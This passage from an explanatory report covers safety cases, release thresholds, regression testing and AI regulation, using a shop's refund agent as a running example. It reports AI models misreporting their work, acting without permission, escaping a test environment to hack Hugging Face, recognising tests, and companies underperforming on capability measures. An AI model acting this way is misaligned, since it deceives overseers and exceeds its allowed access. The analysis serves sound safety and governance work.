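| Qwen3-32B | Kamath and colleagues | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | Kamath and colleagues | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kamath and colleagues | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

The checks themselves are a more likely cause of the difference than model size. Agent-C's solver can compare an identifier with the shop's records, whereas Sah and colleagues relied on a small model to interpret the conversation. Model size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both GLM-4-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, yet it gained about 31 percentage points in the retail tasks and 27 in the airline tasks. Backing up within a call explains only a little of the gain, since Agent-C still reached 36.5 percent in retail and 36.7 percent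 in airline tasks when it had to request whole new calls from Qwen3-8B.

The studies also used different rules, turn limits and simulated customers, and their agents scored very differently even without checks. Nobody has run both systems under the same conditions. Together, the results suggest that blocking calls need not reduce safe completion when the check can read the relevant records and the agent can then choose another call. A prompted verifier that only rejects calls may add overhead with little benefit. Even with Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to complete more than half of the airline tasks.

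### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence with an adapted version of GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim starts at "high" and loses a level for each of four possible problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests too far from real use, and too little data. The lowest grade, "very low", means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

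Seven of the nine main claims receive that grade. They include full compliance with AgentSpec and Agent-C in closed settings, ProbGuard's advance warnings of up to 15.84 seconds without false alarms, and the finding by Sah and colleagues. That finding loses three levels because it comes from one study, on one benchmark, with weaknesses in its reporting.

The other two claims are rated "moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a 2,000-case safety benchmark, and the other is that language models write syntactically valid temporal logic more than 90 percent of the time.

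The ratings start higher than GRADE's normal starting point for observational studies, which is "low". Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer the GRADE standard to lower every rating by one level. They also recommend that several laboratories run the same tasks independently and publish their code and error margins.

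## Deciding on release: thresholds, safety cases and retesting

Before the online shop lets its refund agent talk to customers, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The shop may have a failure rate from sampled conversations, a red team's report and a monitor that enforces the refund rule. An average of the three would mean little, because each concerns a different failure and holds under different conditions. Engineers in older industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

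### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system in a particular setting. Its author divides this claim into smaller ones, each narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test result or a proof. An argument then explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that the method was formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They object to a published AI template that links the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks directly to evidence, without an argument. Without one, it is hard to see which assumptions connect the evidence to the claim.

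For the shop, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to handle returns, and refunds of up to 100 dollars, for retail customers who write in English. The table outlines part of the safety case.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Assumption left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays no refund before an identity check | A monitor that blocks calls | Every refund call passes through the monitor | Whoever passes the check is the customer |
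| It misstates the returns policy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | 3,000 randomly drawn conversations without an error | A worse agent would probably have erred at least once | Next month's customers ask similar things, and the oracle recognises errors |
| It treats customers alike however they phrase a request | Metamorphic tests | Rewording did not change the outcome | The outcome was right in the first place |
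| It does not reveal other customers' data | A red team found no leak after repairs | Skilled people tried and failed | Later attackers will have no better ideas |
| Staff can stop a new kind of failure quickly | Alarms and practice drills | Staff responded in time during the drills | Real failures set off the alarms |

Several safeguards are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the agent approves a fraudulent refund in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and a fraud filter catches 95 percent of those refunds. In a million conversations, the agent would approve 1,000 fraudulent refunds and the filter would miss 50. But if the forged receipts that deceive the agent also deceive the filter, the number missed could approach 1,000.

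Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that safety cases for the most capable AI models argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, with bird-strike tests as only one step. In their scheme, developers eliminate hazards where they can, then reduce the risk from those that remain, and finally record the residual risk, which a named person must accept. For example, if the shop's agent has no access to customers' addresses, no prompt can make it reveal one, so the lack of access is stronger evidence that the addresses are safe from the agent than any red-team report would be.

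Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad effects on developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue for release does have a reason to look for favourable results. Safety engineers call the outcome "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the team had already decided. Having an independent reviewer attack the weakest assumption can reduce this risk, and so can setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

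### Acceptance thresholds

An acceptance threshold is the worst result at which an organisation would still release a system. When a failure has a price, the shop can calculate the threshold:

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable loss per day / (conversations per day × loss per failure)

If a system handles 100,000 conversations a day, each wrong refund loses 50 dollars and the acceptable loss is 500 dollars a day, the highest acceptable failure rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets this rate takes about 30,000 randomly drawn conversations without a failure. If each failure lost 5,000 dollars, the acceptable rate would be 1 in a million and the test would need about three million conversations, so it would be cheaper to cap refunds.

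The same model needs a stricter threshold when it gives doses for a pharmacy, where an error could kill someone, than when it gives a library's opening times, where an error might waste a reader's journey. British safety regulation requires operators to keep risks to life "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest the same principle for catastrophic AI risks, where multiplying even a tiny probability by an apparently infinite harm gives no usable answer. Applying the principle still requires someone to judge what is practicable.

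In their view, regulators, users and developers should decide together how much risk to tolerate. For the most capable models, the company mostly decides alone. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific precautions at each, and be ready to pause if those precautions are not in place.

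Many of the thresholds AI companies publish concern what a model can do, and crossing one triggers extra safeguards but does not rule out release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards.

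### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

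Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the task it was given and making sure it doesn't give up lazily when it meets an obstacle.

OpenAI released a sycophantic model update in 2025 despite its expert testers' doubts, and it had no test for sycophancy. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it had tests for the faults and scrapped the release because of the results. But Jain's statement, quoted in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), does not quantify the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short. Kate Devlin of King's College London objected that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe.

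Cancelling a release does not remove the risk inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its systems had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. Internal controls therefore matter as much as the release decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release.

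OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the company's safety report. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the honesty problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's release threshold apparently allows some regression. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in use, which weakens any safety case that relies on test results.

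### When evidence expires

A change to the system or its users can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact.

| Change | Evidence most at risk |
|---|---|
| New weights | Failure rates, bounds on the output distribution, and probes trained on the old model's internal values |
| New instructions in the prompt | Failure rates and metamorphic tests |
| A new tool | Red-team results, and monitors whose rules do not mention the tool |
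| New users | Failure rates based on earlier users' conversations |

The shop could keep its refund monitor if it changed models, because the monitor applies the same rule to every call. The shop would still have to check how often the monitor blocks the new agent and whether the agent can finish the task after being blocked.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to reason step by step. Half the numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. The June version mostly skipped the reasoning, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. That version called almost every number composite, so it was right about nearly all the composite numbers but only about 2 percent of the primes. A test set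 of only composite numbers would have hidden the fault.

The result for code depended on how the test oracle handled formatting. Chen and colleagues used an automatic judge to check the models' solutions to 50 programming problems, and the share of GPT-4's solutions that it accepted fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had added formatting marks that made its code unusable as submitted. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52 to 70 percent. The newer model was better at programming, but it would have broken any product that ran its output directly.

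Some differences between versions are due to chance, so it is good practice to compare them with the variation between repeated runs of the same version. In an example from models now long out of date, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. Running the same version twice changed 2.8 percent of answers for March and 7.0 percent for June, so randomness explains only a small part of the change.

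### Regression testing

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. For language models, the usual procedure starts with a fixed set of important cases and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning these tests automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or much of the document collection changes. Testers compare the results with earlier ones using the same oracles, then accept the update or return to the old version. The wording of answers may differ as long as the update introduces no factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks.

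*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) adds that operators should request a specific model version by name and log it with every decision. Requesting a specific version would have protected a developer from the change that Chen and colleagues measured, because OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately. It does not protect against faults in the provider's servers, such as those Anthropic had in 2025.

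The overall score can rise while something important gets worse. Suppose the shop has 1,000 tests, 50 of which concern identity checks. An update raises the number of tests passed from 900 to 920 but lowers the number of identity tests passed from 48 to 35. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping tests by risk and giving each group its own threshold. Its example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95 percent for database code, perfect formatting and no security violations.

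The researchers tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable, while structured output changed more. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign that the provider had changed the model without announcing it, but with so few runs, chance could also explain it.

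Chishti and colleagues admit they chose their thresholds by intuition. Chance also makes a strict pass mark unreliable. If a group has 100 independent tests and an updated model must pass more than 95, one with a true pass rate of 97 percent will fail about 18 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 93 percent will pass about 16 percent of the time. More tests would separate the two models better, but running every test after every change is expensive.

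*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of retesting software-repair agents after an update. It groups tests on which the old version behaved similarly, runs a few from each group on the new version, and uses the agent's logs to predict which groups the new version handles worse. Testers can then run those groups first. This order found affected groups earlier than a random order did. A group that looks unchanged in a few runs may still contain a new failure, so the method suits frequent small updates better than a final release decision.

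Developers also retest models that are already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two released models, covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, factual errors and compliance with restrictions. EU rules also require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

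### Quantitative guarantees or layered evidence

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

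The opposing view is that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough, so developers have to rely on several layers of tests, monitors and limits on use. Its central objection can be put as a formula:

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

Here ε is the proved bound on harm within the world model, and δ is the probability of an event that the model excludes. We can estimate δ only by observation. If ε is one in a billion but δ is one in 1,000, the total bound is still slightly above one in 1,000.

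Dalrymple and colleagues' best answer is that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and it can overestimate what might happen. The shop, for instance, could assume that every customer is a fraudster and still prove, without a theory of human behaviour, that the agent never pays out more than 5,000 dollars a day. Agent-C already works in a similar way on a small scale, with the shop's records as its world model.

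This answer is much weaker when harm depends on how people react. Suppose the shop's agent explains how to use a cleaning product. If the world model includes every possible misunderstanding by customers, the verifier would reject almost every answer because it could lead to an injury. To permit useful answers, the developers must make assumptions about how people read instructions, and they can support those assumptions only with evidence from real people. Separately, Feakins and colleagues say that formal methods will probably struggle with the complexity of general-purpose neural networks.

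Layered evidence cannot easily rule out rare disasters. Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion trials without a failure, and the layers may fail together. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who advocates a pause in AI development, told Al Jazeera after the GPT-6.1 Astra decision that developers have "only unreliable heuristics" for controlling AI. Supporters of layered evidence can reply that monitoring at least reveals failures nobody had thought to model, and that developers can limit a system's access until they have watched it for longer. That is enough for the shop, which can refund a customer's money, but when the first failure would be irreversible, a developer without a guarantee has a strong reason not to release the system at all.

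The full programme remains far from practical use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents world models that are both learned and formally checkable as a vision. It cites progress on parts of the problem, including learned models whose error can be measured and methods for safely improving an agent's behaviour. Making machine-checked proofs easier to produce helps with the verifier, but it does not supply an accurate world model or a specification of harm.

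The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. An agent that searches for the plan its world model rates highest may also find one that scores well only because the model is wrong about it.

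## Law, standards and ethical use

A developer can meet every threshold in a safety case and still supply a system to someone who misuses it. Huang and colleagues call for rules on use as well, since a model that nobody can abuse may be impossible to build. One reason is that misuse often depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, a model can write the same donor letter for a real charity and for someone who has invented one, and no check on the text alone can accept the first and reject the second.

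### What technical checks cannot settle

Showing that a system works does not settle whether it should be used. Validation concerns the needs of users, but the people a system affects may not be its users. Suppose an employer wants a model that reads staff emails and predicts who will resign. Employees could reasonably object to the model even if it were accurate, robust and exactly what the employer asked for.

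Technical checks also can't establish consent. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned certain AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July. A classifier can recognise an intimate image but can't tell from it whether the person shown consented. The regulation's preamble therefore calls for providers of systems meant to create such images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

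The same ban divides responsibility for harm between providers and users. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to make such images.

Under this rule, a red team that produces the failure repeatedly has evidence that it is reproducible. The provider then needs evidence that its safeguards, such as refusal training and output filters, prevent the failure or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The regulation does not specify what failure rate is low enough.

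### What the EU AI Act requires now

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include most large language models, and for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses |
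| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for certain AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
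| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

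The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model, require changes or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and can use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

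Most providers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Providers that follow the code are not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

The rules for high-risk systems are more detailed but do not yet apply. The Commission's Joint Research Centre lists requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply them.

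Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release, following a plan included in the technical documentation. The July amendment dropped a compulsory template for this plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

Article 73 will require providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The postponement covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so these monitoring and reporting duties appear to have no practical effect until the new dates.

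A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment gives no test for whether a new version of a language model counts as a significant change to a product built on it. There is a good technical reason to count it as one, because new weights can invalidate much of the earlier evidence.

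Under the Act, a company that turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of that system. The original provider must give it documentation, information about known ways the system fails, and access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the new provider could be responsible for a system whose faults it has little means of investigating.

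Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise other systems. The AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider made the underlying model, so it would normally supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. A national authority would normally supervise a shop's agent built on another company's model.

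### From the word "robustness" to a test

From December 2027, the law will require systems such as those that use a language model to shortlist job applicants to be robust. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but gives no numbers. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured, but Article 15 has no matching duty for robustness. It leaves methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission must encourage others to develop.

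Researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Article 15 links robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and places inputs designed to cause mistakes under cybersecurity. A typing error in an application therefore falls under robustness, while hidden text that an applicant adds to get shortlisted falls under cybersecurity. A proof that substituting a synonym never changes the decision could be evidence for both.

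A European standard should turn this duty into technical requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. A draft on those two subjects, prEN 18229-2, reached public consultation. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) gives 6 January 2026 as the deadline for comments on the Serbian version.

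By July 2026, the same number belonged to a draft on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists 17 European drafts, about half of the committee's 35. None of the 17 is on accuracy and robustness in general, but that work may continue under another number among the unlisted drafts.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks, and one part covers formal methods. The series can help the company choose an assessment method, but the company still needs a pass mark for recruitment.

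*Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal duty into yes-or-no checks. One is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, so a provider could answer yes even if its system did badly in those tests.

Suppose the company runs three tests on 1,000 applications. Adding a random typing error changes the decision for 1 percent of them, and a single paraphrase changes it for 6 percent. When testers try 50 paraphrases of each application, at least one changes the decision for 30 percent. All three figures measure robustness, and the company could report only the first. To link the law to a specific test, a standard would have to define which changes testers may make, how they choose them, and the highest acceptable failure rate.

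The standards for accuracy are also incomplete. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* connects Article 15 of the EU AI Act with ISO/IEC TS 4213, which describes metrics for classification. Those metrics suit a system that sorts applicants into two groups, but testing a chatbot's free-text answers also requires an oracle to judge whether they are correct. ISO/IEC 23282, a standard on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems, was still in development in July 2026.

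### The status and legal effect of standards

European standards have a legal effect that most international standards lack. If a system complies with a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements, and the authorities must prove otherwise. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

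| Standard | Subject | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI within an organisation | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Accuracy of language-processing systems | In development |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published in 2026 |
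| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft submitted for consultation in May 2026 |

EN 18286, the first European standard in the table to be published, concerns how a provider organises its work. This is useful because Anthropic's and OpenAI's past failures arose partly from how they tested and released changes. But a company can follow a sound process and still have no agreed way to measure whether its model is robust.

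ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not show compliance with the Act either. The European Commission explains that the standard's aims and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires, which is why it requested EN 18286.

To speed up the remaining work, the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that delayed drafts could skip the final vote if the consultation ended in approval. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the consultation would then be left for the next version. The first version may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already reported. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, so companies may have less than a year to apply it before the first high-risk requirements begin.

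### The United States and China

US federal guidance on AI testing is largely voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes how organisations can identify, measure and manage risks, but it sets no pass marks for AI systems.

Some states have passed binding rules. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Each developer sets its own risk thresholds in its framework. The law makes it easier for outsiders to see whether a developer follows its own framework, though they may still disagree with what the framework says.

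China's technical document TC260-003, issued in 2024, sets numerical requirements for generative AI services. It calls for tests on at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. In separate tests, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a model from passing by refusing every question.

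These numbers make compliance easier to check than an "appropriate level" does, but they are too loose to control rare, serious failures. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Its developer may also have trained it on similar questions.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover faults that come from training data or arise after release, which testing a model's answers before release may miss.

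### Principles that conflict

Most lists of responsible AI principles include privacy, fairness, transparency, robustness and security. Huang and colleagues point out that many of these terms lack consistent definitions and that improving one property can weaken another. A developer who promises all of them still has to decide what to do when they conflict.

Monitoring, for example, can reduce users' privacy, because most of the conversations it flags for staff to read may be harmless. In the earlier example of a million requests, a second automatic check would prevent staff from reading nearly 1,000 harmless conversations, but it would also miss five more harmful requests.

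Storing conversations creates another risk because the records can leak, as they did at 302.ai. But engineers need records to investigate faults, and privacy rules slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the records needed for a stated check, delete them after a fixed period, and limit who can read them. Huang and colleagues add that users should know whether and how a service will store, use and share their conversations.

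Checking for bias can also require sensitive data. The recruitment company could test its system with invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. However, this test might miss bias triggered by details of real careers, such as gaps caused by illness. To find that bias, the company might need to know which real applicants have a disability.

Article 4a of the amended Act allows a company to use sensitive data to correct bias in exceptional cases. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. These rules protect applicants but make regression testing harder, because the company cannot keep the same data to test the next version. It could keep the overall results and turn the discovered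 fault into synthetic test cases.

Transparency can conflict with security. Huang and colleagues note that developers had published no technical details of their guardrails, and ask whether guardrails should themselves be verified. Publishing these details in full would help independent testers but also attackers. Giving a regulator or an outside evaluator confidential access would avoid much of this conflict, though the public would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

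### Training engineers

These decisions require people who understand the evidence. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that verification and validation were not central to degrees in computer science or data science. Courses that covered the subject often taught students to experiment with test data without a rigorous method. As a result, companies asked engineers with no safety training to build models for critical uses.

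The survey recommends a curriculum that includes formal verification, statistics and methods for explaining AI decisions. It also calls for closer contact between AI researchers and specialists in rigorous design, because the two groups attend separate conferences and use words such as "trustworthiness" differently. As a short-term step, it proposes a reference curriculum with an optional programme on designing safe AI.

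Now that AI systems can write many proofs, such a curriculum could spend less time on constructing them and more on judging whether a formal statement matches the requirement. Engineers also need enough statistics to judge how much evidence a series of tests without a failure provides.

EU law does not require this level of training. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to help staff develop that literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. A short course on using a chatbot may satisfy the duty even if it does not teach staff how to test one.

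Standards bodies have made more progress on ethics training. Portail Qualité lists EN 18274, a published standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, and a draft guide to improving organisations' skills in AI ethics. Having an ethicist question whether a use is right does not remove the need to verify what the system does.

### A pause, a ban or a limit on capability

In 2023, the public debate was largely about whether to regulate AI development or suspend it for six months, as an open letter had proposed. Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to regulate AI. By late 2026, the proposals were more specific about which systems to stop and what would allow development to continue.

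In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability, outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems.

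That objection raises a tradeoff that also applies to runtime monitors. A broad legal definition stops more dangerous systems than a narrow one, but it also stops more harmless ones. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Such a ban would block fewer products, but regulators would still have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from engineers' ordinary use of AI to write code.

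On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed a different approach in which AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, which is lower the better a model predicts text.

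Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, tools can let the same model solve harder problems without changing how well it predicts text.

Kaplan also argued that a company could easily game the measure by making its model worse at predicting the test text while leaving its other abilities intact. Kaplan also expected the limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's performance on tasks without improving its text prediction as much. These are strong objections to using perplexity alone. Companies would find it harder to evade a set of tests that covers several abilities and gives the model the tools it would have in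 use, though they would still have an incentive to underperform.

A better measure would not settle which safeguards are adequate or who decides. If the companies judge one another's evidence, competition may weaken the standard. An independent regulator could apply a stricter standard, and the EU's AI Office already has the power to evaluate models and restrict their sale. If no company could produce the required evidence, the limit would amount to a pause until one could.
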